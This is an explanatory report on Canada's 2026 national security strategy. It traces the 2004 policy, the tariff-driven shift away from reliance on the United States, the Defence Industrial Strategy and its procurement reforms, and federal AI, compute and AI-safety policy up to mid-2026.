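# Canada's 2026 National Security Strategy and the Place of Technology in It

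## Canada's 2004 national security policy and the two decades without a successor

On 29 October 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a national security strategy, the Privy Council Office's *The Plan for a Stronger Canada* (2026). The Privy Council Office is the department that supports the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Canada had published only one such document before, in April 2004. Four prime ministers held office in the 22 years between the two documents.

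### What a national security strategy is

A national security strategy is a government's written account of what it intends to protect, which dangers call for a national response, and how its armed forces, diplomats, police, intelligence agencies and economic ministries will work together against them. The hard part is deciding what to leave out. The University of Ottawa's *A National Security Strategy for the 2020s* (2022), written by a task force of former senior officials, separates national threats from lesser ones by scale. A hacker who breaks into a home computer harms one household, while a successful attack on the country's main financial institutions threatens the nation. The task force warned that security drives all government policy if it is defined too widely, and that the government misses newer dangers if the definition is too narrow. In practice, the concept has widened. According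 to Lang and Waddingham's *Elbows Up* (2026), a teaching case from Queen's University, it began with military threats and espionage, took in terrorism from the 1960s, and now extends to climate disasters, public health and technology.

In Canada, the Privy Council Office publishes the national security strategy because the subject involves too many ministries for any one of them to be responsible for it. In the Government of Canada's *Mandate Letter of the National Security and Intelligence Advisor*, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau told Nathalie Drouin, his principal adviser on security, to lead the drafting and take the strategy through the National Security Council, a committee he chaired. The Department of National Defence writes the defence policy, which is narrower and covers what the armed forces are for, what they need and what that will cost.

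A strategy is also not a law. It creates no offences and gives no agency new powers, and Parliament can legislate on security without one, as it did in 2024 when it passed Bill C-70. The bill created new foreign interference offences and gave new authorities to the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS). The 2004 national security policy was still in place, and the words "foreign interference" do not appear in it, as Chartier (2024) pointed out in *As Canada Grapples With Foreign Interference*, published in The Epoch Times. The US strategy has a statutory basis, which the CDA Institute's *What Trump's National Security Strategy Means for Canada* traces to a legal requirement to justify defence spending to Congress. Canadian prime ministers have no such duty, so they can decide whether and when to publish a strategy.

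### Securing an Open Society

Paul Martin's government chose to publish a national security policy in its first months. Anne McLellan, the Deputy Prime Minister, tabled it in Parliament on 27 April 2004, according to the Government of Canada (2004). The Privy Council Office's *Securing an Open Society* (2004) reflects the years just after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Osama bin Laden had named Canada as a target in November 2002. The SARS epidemic and a blackout across Ontario and eight American states followed in 2003, and in March 2004 bombers struck commuter trains in Madrid. The policy listed eight threats, in this order: terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, failed states, foreign espionage, natural disasters, vulnerable infrastructure, organised crime and pandemics.

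The 2004 policy named three national interests: protecting Canadians at home and abroad, making sure that Canada did not become a base for threats to its allies, and contributing to international security. It treated the underlying problem as administrative. Canada's Auditor General had criticised the lack of integration among security agencies, and the government feared that one office would hold a warning that another needed. The policy therefore set out a single process for every kind of emergency, from a terrorist attack to another outbreak like SARS. Analysts would assess a threat, agencies would try to prevent it, emergency managers would deal with the consequences if prevention failed, and reviewers would then evaluate how the system had performed.

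The policy's six strategic areas, with the new money for each in Canadian dollars, were these:

| Area | Main measures | New money |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | More collection, a central threat assessment centre, stronger review of agencies | $167 million |
| Emergency planning and management | A round-the-clock operations centre, protection of critical infrastructure, cyber-security | $105 million |
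| Public health emergencies | A Public Health Agency, emergency response teams, restocked medical supplies | None within the package; $665 million over three years in the 2004 budget |
| Transportation security | A six-point marine security plan, air cargo, background checks on workers | $308 million |
| Border security | Biometric passports, electronic fingerprints, refugee system reform | $110 million |
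| International security | Counter-terrorism, non-proliferation, help for failing states | None within the package; aid funds for counter-terrorism training |

Three of the new bodies were meant to connect these efforts. The Integrated Threat Assessment Centre was based in CSIS but was to draw staff from across government, including the federal police, the signals intelligence agency, the foreign ministry and the border service. Britain, the United States and Australia had already built similar centres. The National Security Advisory Council brought in experts from outside government to advise on implementing the policy. The Cross-Cultural Roundtable on Security gave members of ethnic and religious communities a channel to ministers at a time when some of those communities felt caught in the front line of counter-terrorism. Public Safety Canada's *Securing an Open Society* records that all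 three were set up.

Lang and Waddingham say the policy was motivated both by the attacks and by Ottawa's need to reassure Washington that Canada was not a security risk to the United States. The spending is consistent with this, since about 60 per cent of the $690 million went to marine and border security. By contrast, the task force that was to write a national cyber-security strategy got $5 million, according to the breakdown in CBC News' *Canadian Security*, though another $85 million went to securing the government's critical information systems.

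The 2004 policy dealt with technology mainly as a matter of protecting computer networks from attack and screening people and cargo. Martin's government wanted passports with a digitised photograph on a chip, instant fingerprint matching, and electronic seals on shipping containers. It also acknowledged that foreign states stole Canadian industrial secrets. The policy did not address who made the chips and software Canada relied on, or what would happen if a supplier withheld them.

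The 2004 policy presents allies purely as an advantage. Canada alone "could not replicate" what it gained from intelligence-sharing, and NATO was the country's "best insurance policy". After the 2003 blackout spread through infrastructure shared with the United States, the government proposed to plan more closely with the United States. That was the sensible conclusion in 2004, and hardly anyone in Ottawa would have drawn another. In his foreword to the Plan, Carney describes the same deep integration with other countries as a vulnerability.

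### After 2006

Martin lost office to Stephen Harper's Conservatives in 2006. Da Mota (2026), research director of the Canadian Shield Institute, a think tank, writes in a single sentence of *Canada's National Security Framework Will Live or Die By How It Treats Digital Sovereignty* that the policy then "largely fell flat" because the change of government undermined the follow-through. That judgement fits the policy as a guiding framework better than it fits the institutions the policy produced, several of which long outlasted Martin's government. Chartier found the threat assessment centre still at work in 2024, although the Harper government had renamed it the Integrated Terrorism Assessment Centre and narrowed its mandate to match. The Public Health Agency and the Government Operations Centre also survived. Trudeau set up the committee of parliamentarians that Martin had promised in 2017,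 13 years after the policy.

Canada stopped trying to treat all these things as one system and to keep funding it. A contributor to HSToday, an American homeland-security publication, argues that the 2004 pandemic provisions were adequate on paper but that later governments failed to fully implement and fund them.

The University of Ottawa task force argued that the policy went unreplaced because neither Canadians nor their governments took national security seriously, after so long under American protection and without a mass attack on the scale of the 1985 Air India bombing. The task force quoted Senator Raoul Dandurand, who told an international gathering in 1924 that Canadians lived in "a fireproof house". Vincent Rigby, who co-directed the task force and was a former national security adviser to the prime minister, later added that officials disliked putting so much work into a document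 that might be out of date in six months.

Lang and Waddingham searched the speeches from the throne, in which each government sets out its priorities, and found national security in two of Harper's five, none of Trudeau's four, and not in Carney's 2025 speech. This is a crude measure, since the Trudeau government legislated on security without mentioning it in a throne speech. Still, it suggests that a prime minister stood to lose little by not replacing the 2004 policy.

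### Partial strategies

Governments continued to make security policy piecemeal. Public Safety Canada has national strategies for counter-terrorism and cyber-security, National Defence issued defence policies in 2017 and 2024, and the foreign ministry published an Indo-Pacific Strategy in November 2022 that touched on security along with trade and human rights.

The piece closest to technology is the National Cyber Security Strategy, which David McGuinty, then Minister of Public Safety, released on 6 February 2025. It replaced a 2018 strategy that had produced two lasting bodies, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and a police centre for coordinating cybercrime investigations. The new strategy calls for governments, companies, universities and Indigenous communities to share information about threats faster. It also aims to make Canada a leader in the cyber-security industry and to detect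 and disrupt attackers. It leaves the details to later action plans. The Government of Canada (2025) put the initial funding at $37.8 million over six years, or a little over $6 million a year. McGuinty's department also presented closer alignment with "our U.S. partners" as one of the strategy's benefits, a position little changed since 2004.

### Calls for a full strategy

Pressure for a more complete strategy had been building since the start of the decade. In the fall of 2020, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank in Ontario, began a project that produced ten thematic reports and a capstone. The capstone, *Reimagining a Canadian National Security Strategy* (Shull and Wark, 2021), called for a government review that would end in a published strategy. The University of Ottawa task force followed in May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.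 Its members included former CSIS directors and national security advisers. The task force wanted a public review first, arguing that a strategy is "meaningless" if politicians ignore it. It also wanted the prime minister to chair a cabinet-level body on security.

They also wrote, with some care, that a polarised United States had become a less predictable partner, a subject Martin's government had not addressed. Global News reported that Thomas Juneau, the other co-director, still expected the United States to remain Canada's closest ally but saw "serious reasons to be concerned".

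In *Economic Security is National Security*, the Business Council of Canada called for a strategy with economic security as a central pillar. Economic security means protecting a country's supplies, industries, technology and finance from disruption or coercion, for example by ensuring that a power company can still get spare parts when a foreign government blocks their export. The Council cited a study that found Canada depended strategically on China for at least 367 categories of goods, 83 of which serve critical infrastructure.

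Such dependence invites what scholars call weaponised interdependence, in which one country uses another's dependence to put pressure on it. Canada had already experienced this in 2019 and 2020, when, by the Council's account, Chinese measures against Canadian canola cost farmers more than $2.35 billion in lost exports and lower prices. The Council was concerned about such pressure from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Its remedy included a "NATO for trade" in which allies would resist the pressure together.

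Strategic autonomy is a country's ability to make its own choices when another country, whether an ally or an adversary, applies pressure. Carney expressed this idea in February 2026 when he said that Canada should never be held "hostage" by other nations over its own security (The Canadian Press, *Canada has 'relied too heavily' on other countries for protection, Carney says*, 2026).

### A promise and a stalled draft

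The Trudeau government relented in April 2024. Its new defence policy, in the Government of Canada's chapter *Our Vision for Defence*, committed to publishing a national security strategy every four years and reviewing defence policy on the same cycle. The stated purpose was to end policy reviews at irregular and unpredictable intervals. In November 2024, Trudeau's letter to Drouin set a 2025 deadline for the first strategy. Carney's government will also update the Plan at least every four years, according to Xinhua's *Canada unveils first national security strategy in over 20 years* (2026). No statute requires either government's commitment to be kept.

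The 2025 deadline passed without a strategy. On 20 March 2025, six days after Carney took office, John Hannaford, then head of the public service, told him in a memo that many of the assumptions behind the draft were "no longer valid" because Canada's strategic environment had changed. The Canadian Press' *Shifting global picture disrupted Canada's national security strategy update* (2025) describes the memo, which was released through an access-to-information request. Heavy redactions hide which assumptions Hannaford meant, and the Privy Council Office declined to disclose them. The timing suggests that they concerned the United States. President Donald Trump had by then imposed tariffs on Canadian goods and repeatedly threatened to make Canada an American state. Six weeks before the memo, McGuinty had released a cyber strategy that presented closer alignment with Washington as a benefit.

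In September 2025 Carney said only that a new policy would appear "in due course". Wesley Wark, co-author of the 2021 report, suspected that officials wanted to express Canada's own interests but also to avoid provoking the Trump administration during trade talks. He saw "zero political gain" in releasing the policy and expected it to remain unpublished. Rigby thought the trouble with Washington made a strategy more urgent. He predicted that the government would acknowledge difficult times with the United States in any strategy but still describe the United States as a committed ally. Carney published a strategy a year later.

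## The turn away from reliance on the United States, 2025 to mid-2026

On 7 January 2025, two weeks before he returned to office, Donald Trump said he would use "economic force" to join Canada to the United States. On 1 February he ordered a 25 per cent tariff on most Canadian goods and a 10 per cent tariff on Canadian energy. The tariffs took effect on 4 March, and a tariff on steel and aluminium from all countries followed on 12 March. Trump soon exempted goods that complied with the North American trade agreement, but he kept the metal tariffs and doubled them in June.

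Canada and the United States had fought over trade before, most often over lumber, but Ottawa had not treated those disputes as a matter of national security. This time the United States, which bought most of Canada's exports and supplied most of its weapons, combined tariffs with talk of annexation. The Business Council had described this kind of pressure as something China or Russia might apply. The first effect on policy was probably to stall the draft security strategy. The government also set up a $5 billion Strategic Response Fund for industries hurt by the tariffs, and later opened it to defence projects.

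### From the Munk School to Davos

In a speech at the Munk School in Toronto on 9 June 2025, Prime Minister Carney set out a plan to rebuild Canada's armed forces. He said that only one of the country's four submarines was seaworthy and that less than half of its maritime fleet and land vehicles worked. He described the United States as beginning to "monetize its hegemony", charging for access to its market while contributing less to collective security. He also said that Canada should stop sending three quarters of its defence capital spending to the United States.

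In the speech, Carney promised to spend about $63 billion on defence within the fiscal year, which would meet NATO's target of 2 per cent of GDP five years early. He also promised a new procurement agency, a defence research bureau, a new defence policy and Canadian participation in Europe's rearmament programme. Later that month, NATO members agreed to aim for 5 per cent of GDP by 2035, including 1.5 per cent for infrastructure and resilience. Carney created the procurement agency in October, and the budget of 4 November 2025 committed $81.8 billion to defence.

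In a speech to the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, Carney described a "rupture in the world order" and great powers acting without constraint, and argued that middle powers such as Canada could build a new order together (Carney, 2026, *‘The Old Order is Not Coming Back’*). Trump was then threatening allies with tariffs and pressing to acquire Greenland from Denmark, a fellow NATO member (Global News, *Read the full transcript of Carney’s speech to World Economic Forum*). *Canada Takes the World Stage at Davos*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, also identifies Canadian fear of harsh American demands in the coming renegotiation of the North American trade pact as a motive. The speech won wide praise, though not from Trump (Berry and Shelton, 2026, *Canada's Carney says world order 'in the midst of a rupture'*).

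Carney's January speech at Davos changed the government's public argument more than its programme. In June he had presented the United States mainly as an ally on which Canada relied too much, but at Davos he said the system that had made such reliance safe was finished. In the second week of February, Defence Minister David McGuinty signed an agreement for Canada to join Security Action for Europe (SAFE), the European Union's joint defence procurement scheme. Ottawa had been seeking the agreement since the previous summer, before Davos. Canada was the first non-European country to join.

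### The Defence Industrial Strategy

Carney launched the Defence Industrial Strategy on 17 February 2026 at the Montreal plant of CAE, a maker of flight simulators. In the Prime Minister of Canada's transcript, *Prime Minister Carney launches Canada’s first Defence Industrial Strategy*, he said that strategic autonomy did not mean isolation. He said Canada should have enough industry of its own to be a partner rather than a dependent, and enough partners that no single government's decision could leave it without equipment.

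The Government of Canada's *Canada’s Defence Industrial Strategy* (2026) turns that idea into five "pillars":

1. **Relations with industry.** Companies are to get earlier notice of what the military will buy, faster security clearances, and a permanent Defence Advisory Forum with ministers. Carney said many Canadian firms found it easier to sell to foreign governments than to their own.
2. **Procurement.** A new Defence Investment Agency applies the Build-Partner-Buy rule to all future defence acquisitions.
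3. **Innovation, exports and skills.** The measures include $4 billion in loans, venture capital and advice through the Business Development Bank of Canada, $244 million for smaller firms developing defence technology, and $105 million over three years for a drone research hub.
4. **Supply chains.** Canada is to make its own nitrocellulose, a propellant for artillery shells, from 2029, and to stockpile critical minerals. It already produces 10 of the 12 raw materials that NATO considers critical to defence.
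5. **Domestic partners.** Ottawa will work with provinces, territories and Indigenous governments, especially in the Arctic, where it plans $2.67 billion of military support hubs over 10 to 20 years.

The strategy's own budget is $6.6 billion, which is part of the $81.8 billion in the November budget. The Prime Minister of Canada's launch release gives a total of "over half a trillion dollars", which combines $180 billion of defence procurement and $290 billion of related infrastructure over ten years with $125 billion of expected benefits elsewhere in the economy. The first two items come to $470 billion, so the total passes half a trillion only if the economic benefits count as investment. A note under the strategy's diagram calls the figures indicative projections that depend on the government meeting its targets.

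### Build, partner or buy

The rule starts from a list of "sovereign capabilities", meaning those that Canada needs to protect its sovereignty and keep its promises to allies. A capability belongs on the list if Canada's defence depends on it, if Canadian industry is strong in it or could become so, and if allies want to buy it. The last condition concerns exports more than sovereignty. Read literally, it would exclude a capability that Canada badly needed but its allies did not want to buy.

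The first list has ten entries: aerospace, ammunition, digital systems, maintenance of equipment in service, personnel protection, sensors, space, specialised manufacturing such as ships and land vehicles, training and simulation, and uncrewed systems. Digital systems include secure cloud, AI and quantum computing, and Ottawa also has civilian programmes for these technologies.

For each purchase the Defence Investment Agency then works through the options in order:

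- **Build.** If the equipment falls within a sovereign capability or an existing Canadian strength, the contract will "typically" go to a Canadian firm. Ottawa can use the national security exception, a provision in trade agreements that lets a government set aside the usual rules on open bidding.
- **Partner.** If Canada cannot build the whole system, or gains something by sharing the work, it develops or produces the equipment with an ally or a multinational firm. The government will look first to Europe, the United Kingdom and the Indo-Pacific. Partners must share technology and intellectual property.
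- **Buy.** If neither route is feasible, Canada buys a finished product from an ally. The seller must reinvest in Canadian industry, and Canada must control how it operates and maintains the equipment.

The control condition addresses the risk that a foreign government or manufacturer could restrict the software updates, technical drawings and intellectual property a buyer needs to keep a networked military aircraft or vehicle working. A country that owns the equipment may therefore still need permission to use it fully.

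Satellite communications in the Arctic show how the rule works when Canadian firms are ready. The military had few options there, and Duggan (2025) of The Canadian Press reported that most were commercial networks. The rule pointed to Build because satellite communications are on the sovereign list, under space, and two Canadian companies could supply the system between them. Telesat was preparing a constellation of low-orbit satellites called Lightspeed, and MDA Space builds satellites.

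In December 2025 the Government of Canada (2025) made Telesat and MDA Space strategic partners in its Arctic military satellite project, an unusual arrangement that brings industry in near the start. The partnership began with a $2.92 million contract for engineering and analysis. On 4 August 2026 the Government of Canada (2026) announced an initial contract of about $2.3 billion for Telesat, with two option periods worth another $432 million. Telesat will enlarge its Lightspeed constellation from 156 to 225 satellites, according to SpaceQ, and MDA Space received a $474 million manufacturing contract. The project dates back to at least 2008, when Telesat first answered a government request for information about it (Radio Canada International, 2026).

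Canada took the second route for airborne radar, although aerospace and sensors are both on the sovereign list. In May 2026 Carney opened negotiations for the GlobalEye, which combines a surveillance system from Saab of Sweden with the Global 6500 jet made by Bombardier, a Canadian company. Canadian workers are to build at least 40 of the aircraft over 15 years, including those for export, and may make some radar components. The jet still has 20 per cent American content.

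The P-8A, an American maritime patrol aircraft, is an example of the third route, though its purchase predates the rule. Ottawa bought it without a competition, largely because it would work smoothly with allied forces.

Being on the list therefore does not settle the matter, since the ten categories cover most of what a military buys. The decision in these cases depended on whether Canadian companies could deliver the complete system or only part of it. Arctic satellites were an easy case, and the partnership with Telesat and MDA Space came two months before the strategy. The choice would be harder if a Canadian firm could do the work but would deliver later and charge more than a foreign supplier. The government concedes that building at home may affect cost and timing, but it sets no limit on the extra cost or delay and leaves those trade-offs to the Defence Investment Agency.

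### Targets without starting points

All the main targets have a ten-year deadline, but the government published a clear baseline for only some of them.

| Measure | Target | Published baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of defence acquisitions awarded to Canadian firms | 70 per cent | None |
| Defence exports | Up 50 per cent | No dollar figure; 49 per cent of the industry's output is sold abroad |
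| Defence industry revenue | Up more than 240 per cent | $14.3 billion in 2022 |
| Jobs | 125,000 more | 81,200 or 61,200 in 2022, depending on the document |
| Government spending on defence research | Up 85 per cent | None |
| Equipment fit for service | 75 per cent of maritime, 80 per cent of land and 85 per cent of aerospace fleets | Less than half for maritime and land fleets in June 2025; none for aerospace |

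The missing baseline matters most for the 70 per cent target, which is the best measure of whether Canada is relying less on foreign suppliers. Carney's remark that three quarters of capital spending went to America suggests that Canada is far from the target. But capital spending is only part of defence acquisitions, which also include maintenance work that Canadian firms may already do. Without a starting figure, nobody outside government can tell how ambitious the target is or measure progress towards it.

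Some of the published figures conflict. The strategy attributes 81,200 jobs and $9.6 billion of GDP to the defence industry, while the release issued with it gives 61,200 jobs and $7.4 billion. The strategy gives revenue growth of more than 240 per cent, but Carney said 220 per cent at the launch and again in May. The difference is almost $3 billion a year, based on 2022 revenue.

Canada sends 69 per cent of its defence exports to its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, including the United States. The target of increasing defence exports by 50 per cent would reduce dependence on the American market only if much of the growth came from other countries, which the target does not require.

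Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre dismissed the strategy as a "salad bowl of buzzwords", The Canadian Press reported on the day of the launch. He wanted the government to cut bureaucracy and streamline its purchasing. The buzzword criticism is fair for the targets that lack a baseline and for phrases such as "North Star", which the government applies to buying Canadian. It is less fair for Build-Partner-Buy, which changes who gets the first chance at a contract. Carney agreed that bureaucracy was a problem, calling procurement "too slow, too fragmented and too reactive". But his solution added an agency, an advisory forum, a research council, a research bureau and an export unit.

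### The Defence Investment Agency and BOREALIS

Three departments had shared responsibility for major defence purchases. National Defence decided what the forces needed, the industry department negotiated economic benefits, and the procurement department ran the purchase. The Defence Investment Agency brings these decisions together for projects worth more than $100 million. The Prime Minister chose Doug Guzman, a former deputy chair of the Royal Bank of Canada, to run it. The agency started inside the procurement department, and the government promised to make it independent by law.

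BOREALIS, the Bureau of Research, Engineering and Advanced Leadership in Innovation and Science, is to coordinate defence research in fields such as AI, quantum technology and cyber-security, and help put results into use faster. It is also to create a network of secure sites where academics with security clearance can work with government and companies. The strategy called for a detailed roadmap and a first round of research projects by the third quarter of 2026.

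BOREALIS has an initial budget of $68.2 million over three years, or less than $23 million a year. The drone hub gets about 50% more over the same period. The BOREALIS budget is enough to coordinate other people's research and pay for some projects, but hardly enough to give Canada a technological lead in three expensive fields. BOREALIS will probably matter more if the military goes on to buy what it funds. During consultations, companies had told the government that its innovation programmes often led to no contract.

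### Changing how Ottawa buys

The spring 2026 legislation was meant to close that gap. In *Analyzing the Defence Investment Agency Act*, Philippe Lagassé, a former member of the independent panel that reviews Canadian defence acquisitions, examines the bill as first tabled. He explains that competition would remain the default, but a new minister could waive it if, in the minister's opinion, one of a long list of exceptions applied. One exception covered products whose research the government had funded, including through BOREALIS, and another covered purchases that would support an industry important to national or economic security.

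The broadest exception covered equipment that works with, or can replace, equipment Canada or an allied government already has. Lagassé first thought it would let Ottawa buy much more American equipment without competition, since the same reasoning had justified the P-8A, but then noted that it would work equally well for European or Indo-Pacific suppliers. But Canada's forces already operate closely with American ones, so a minister in a hurry could easily use the exception to choose an American product. A law meant to speed up procurement could therefore weaken the effort to diversify.

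The House of Commons completed second reading of the measure, Bill C-31, on 3 June, according to BLG's *Bill C-31 proposes major Defence Production Act changes affecting Canadian defence procurement* (2026). A member said in the Commons debate that the government had proposed $103.8 million over five years to run the agency as a separate body (openparliament.ca).

A week earlier, on 27 May, Canada's Prime Minister had announced changes to the Industrial and Technological Benefits Policy in a speech at CANSEC, the defence industry's trade show in Ottawa. The policy requires a company that wins a large defence contract to do business in Canada equal to the contract's value. The threshold is $500 million, according to Cabin Radio, a northern news outlet. About half of the commitments involve work on the equipment Canada is buying. The rest can be investment in research, suppliers or training,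 and the government complained that foreign contractors often met their commitments by investing in their own Canadian subsidiaries.

The new policy makes it more attractive to work with Canadian-based suppliers:

- A supplier with at least 70 per cent Canadian content counts as though it had 100 per cent.
- A new type of credit rewards contractors that build or expand a Canadian plant, pay for research, or transfer intellectual property to a Canadian company.
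- Officials have a 90-day standard for approvals.

The government had also proposed replacing the policy's 17 priority industries with the ten sovereign capabilities. Under the 70 per cent rule, a contractor that places a $10 million order with a qualifying supplier can claim the full $10 million, even if only $7 million of the work is Canadian. The government is accepting less domestic content for each dollar of credit in the hope that contractors will use Canadian suppliers more often.

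Carney also announced a Strategic Partnerships Framework that applies the Telesat approach more widely. Selected companies will invest in Canadian research and supply chains, and the government will be their main early customer. In the same speech, he treated digital technology as part of defence, calling for "unimpeded access to artificial intelligence" and a sovereign cloud for intelligence work.

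On 6 October the government tabled Bill C-40, the Strengthening Canada's Defence Sector Act, which would change the agency's legal form again by making it a Crown corporation, a state-owned company with its own board. Boucher (2026), in *New Defence Investment Agency Crown corporation to speed up buying*, reports that the government expects the change to speed up purchases and make it easier to recruit from outside the public service. The bill reverses the position that Stephen Fuhr, the secretary of state for defence procurement, took in the spring. According to paNOW's *Liberals table bill to make Defence Investment Agency a Crown corporation* (2026), he had rejected a Crown corporation because an ordinary agency would give the government more control over spending.

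Lagassé (2026), in *Defence Investment Incorporated*, considers the second design better. The corporation would be exempt from many of the government's standard contracting rules, but a new associate minister of national defence could give it binding orders. He took that minister's place in the defence portfolio as a sign that the needs of the armed forces had won out over industrial policy, although he was unsure how far. He worries most about accountability, because the corporation will spend billions at arm's length from government and ministers will be tempted to blame it when a purchase goes wrong.

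A Commons committee was still examining the bill on 23 November. According to Lord (2026), in *Ottawa veut élargir le mandat de l'Agence d’investissement de la défense*, Fuhr told members that dividing contracts by value could make things harder for small and medium-sized firms. National Defence generally handles contracts worth up to $7.5 million, the procurement department handles those between $7.5 million and $100 million, and the agency handles the rest. Guzman said the agency's threshold might fall to $40 million, which he admitted was still high for many companies. He warned that the agency, with about 160 employees, could not take on many more contracts.

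## Canadian policy on AI, computing and quantum technology before October 2026

Canada published the world's first national AI strategy in 2017. By then, Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Richard Sutton in Edmonton had already done much of the research behind modern AI. The 2017 federal budget gave the strategy $125 million, and the 2021 budget renewed it with about $443 million over ten years. The money supported a research institute in each of the three cities (the Vector Institute, Mila and Amii) and paid for long-term research posts called Canada CIFAR AI Chairs. There were 143 chairs in June 2026, according to *Canada's new AI strategy is ambitious and the hard part starts now* (Friesen, 2026).

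Canada's research thrived, but the companies that grew out of it often left the country. Nearly 70 per cent of Canadian-led startups end up with headquarters abroad, according to *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026). Canadian researchers train their models on foreign cloud platforms, and Canadian companies store sensitive data in other countries.

### Public money for computing power

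AI compute means the specialised chips and data centres on which AI models train and run. In the 2024 budget, the Trudeau government promised $2 billion for it, which officials later divided as follows:

- up to $1 billion for public supercomputers
- up to $700 million for the AI Compute Challenge, which helps companies build commercial data centres
- up to $300 million for the AI Compute Access Fund, which pays part of the computing bills of small and medium-sized firms

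In June 2026 the government said it would "continue delivering on" more than $2 billion in existing compute investments, but did not say how much it had spent. It set 2031 as the date for a new public supercomputer.

In BetaKit's *Q&A* in July 2026, AI minister Evan Solomon described the Access Fund's early problems. The fund paid 50 per cent of the cost if a firm used an international provider and 67 per cent if it used a Canadian one. His department had expected a few hundred applications but received what he called a "firehose" of them, and vetting took a long time. Solomon, who had inherited the fund's design from the previous government, promised faster processing and a stronger incentive to use Canadian companies.

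Ottawa changed the terms of the AI Compute Access Fund on 26 November, four weeks after the Plan. It added $700 million, which brought the fund to $1 billion (Telecompaper, *Canadian govt boosts investment in AI Compute Access Fund*). The fund now pays 80 per cent of the cost when a firm buys computing from a sovereign provider (Nichols, 2026, *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs*). Firms that use other providers based in Canada can claim up to 50 per cent (Faisal, 2026, *Canada Pours Another $700 Million Into AI Compute*).

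The new subsidy rates let a Canadian provider charge much more than before and still compete with a foreign one. Under the old rates, a customer paid a third of a Canadian provider's bill or half of a foreign one's, so the Canadian company could charge about one and a half times as much as its rival at the same final cost to the customer. Under the new rates, the customer pays a fifth of the Canadian bill or half of the foreign one, so the Canadian company can charge two and a half times as much. The subsidy should win customers for Canadian-owned clouds, but it also weakens the pressure on them to lower their prices.

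### The Canadian AI Safety Institute

The Trudeau government opened the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with $50 million over five years to study the risks of advanced AI. In June 2026 Carney's government promised another $50 million so that the Institute could track new risks, do more technical research and publish evaluations of AI models. Canada is also working with Australia's AI safety institute on evaluation methods.

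The Institute does research and has no power to keep a model off the market. Canada also has no general AI law. The Trudeau government's bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. If the Institute found a model dangerous, ministers would have to act under another law or persuade the developer to change it.

### The June 2026 strategy

Solomon held a 30-day public consultation in October 2025 and promised a new strategy by the end of the year. Carney launched it in Toronto on 4 June 2026 under the title *AI for All*, after more than 11,000 submissions and advice from a 28-member task force.

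The government reasons that Canadians will benefit from AI only if they use it, that they will use it only if they trust it, and that the benefits will stay in Canada only if the country has some control over the underlying technology. The six "pillars" follow from this. Two of them, protecting citizens and working with allies, are meant to build trust. Two more, training people and helping businesses use AI, are meant to create opportunity. The other two, infrastructure under Canadian control and larger Canadian AI companies, are meant to support sovereignty.

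The main sums attached to the strategy are these:

| Measure | Money | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Compute Access Fund | $700 million | Cheaper computing for small and medium-sized firms |
| Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative | $500 million | AI adoption and commercialisation through regional agencies |
| Canadian Tech Growth Fund | $500 million | Growth capital for AI companies, sometimes in return for shares |
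| National AI institutes | Nearly $350 million | More research chairs, and help turning research into companies |
| Health mission | $200 million | Better health outcomes, partly through shared hospital data |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | $50 million | Risk research and model evaluations |
| Creative Technology Program | $50 million | Help for artists who want to use AI |
| CanCode | $30 million | Digital skills for schoolchildren and teachers |

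These total about $2.4 billion, close to the "more than $2.3 billion" that Friesen reported. Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* found that the strategy combined new measures with ones already announced.

### Compute under Canadian control

The government cites an estimate that Canadian companies will need 5.5 gigawatts of AI compute by 2030 (the industry measures data centres by the electricity they can draw). The government expects the largest cloud companies, most of them American, to supply much of this, and says it will continue to welcome their investment where Canadians clearly benefit. It also wants a "sovereign alternative", meaning large data centres run under Canadian control and Canadian law. Government and industry would be the customers, and private investors would supply most of the capital.

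Prospective partners had proposed 850 megawatts by 2030, about 15 per cent of the estimated need, with room to grow to 2.3 gigawatts. This was still a proposal in June because the government was finalising the partnerships. The government had separately pledged 500 megawatts in the November budget, and Nichols (2026) covers that pledge in *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge*.

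Electricity supply may limit the plan as much as funding. The Government of Canada presents the grid as a national advantage because more than 83 per cent of it runs on renewable and low-emission sources, but concedes that little power is available today for large AI projects. It plans to double the grid by 2050, two decades after the compute target. Alberta, whose grid has comparatively high emissions, also accounts for more than 90 per cent of planned AI data centre projects, according to law firm DLA Piper's *Canada unveils national AI strategy* (2026).

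The government took the build-partner-buy rule from the Defence Industrial Strategy and applied it to AI infrastructure. It wants systems that a foreign government cannot restrict or withdraw. The risk became clear within weeks, when the US government told the American company Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its two most powerful models. Canada had just gained access to Mythos, a powerful model that Anthropic had kept from general release. The US government later let Anthropic reopen access. Solomon told BetaKit that the episode had been "a clarification moment" for some people. Canadian data centres would not have protected Canada's access, because the restriction applied to the models.

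Reducing this dependence could cause trouble with the United States. Friesen reports that the US Trade Representative listed Canada's Sovereign Cloud Initiative as a trade concern for the first time in 2026, as the two countries approached a review of the North American trade agreement. She warns that future Canadian AI laws could become bargaining chips in those talks.

### Getting businesses to use AI

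Statistics Canada found that 12 per cent of Canadian businesses used AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025. Among small and medium-sized firms, the share was about 8 per cent, compared with 26 per cent in Germany and 18 per cent in France. Most firms that did not use AI saw no benefit in it for the goods or services they sell. The government attributes this view to a failure to show firms practical uses, and its remedies include $500 million in financing from the Business Development Bank of Canada, advice through regional agencies, and free basic training for everyone.

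The target is for 60 per cent of businesses to use AI by 2034. That requires an average rise of more than five percentage points a year, but firms' own plans implied a rise of only 2.5 points in the year to mid-2026. Adoption could speed up as the tools improve. The target is very ambitious on the Statistics Canada measure, but it would be easy to meet under a looser definition that counted firms that had merely tried AI, because nearly half of the owners of smaller firms had already tried generative AI.

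### Safety without an AI law

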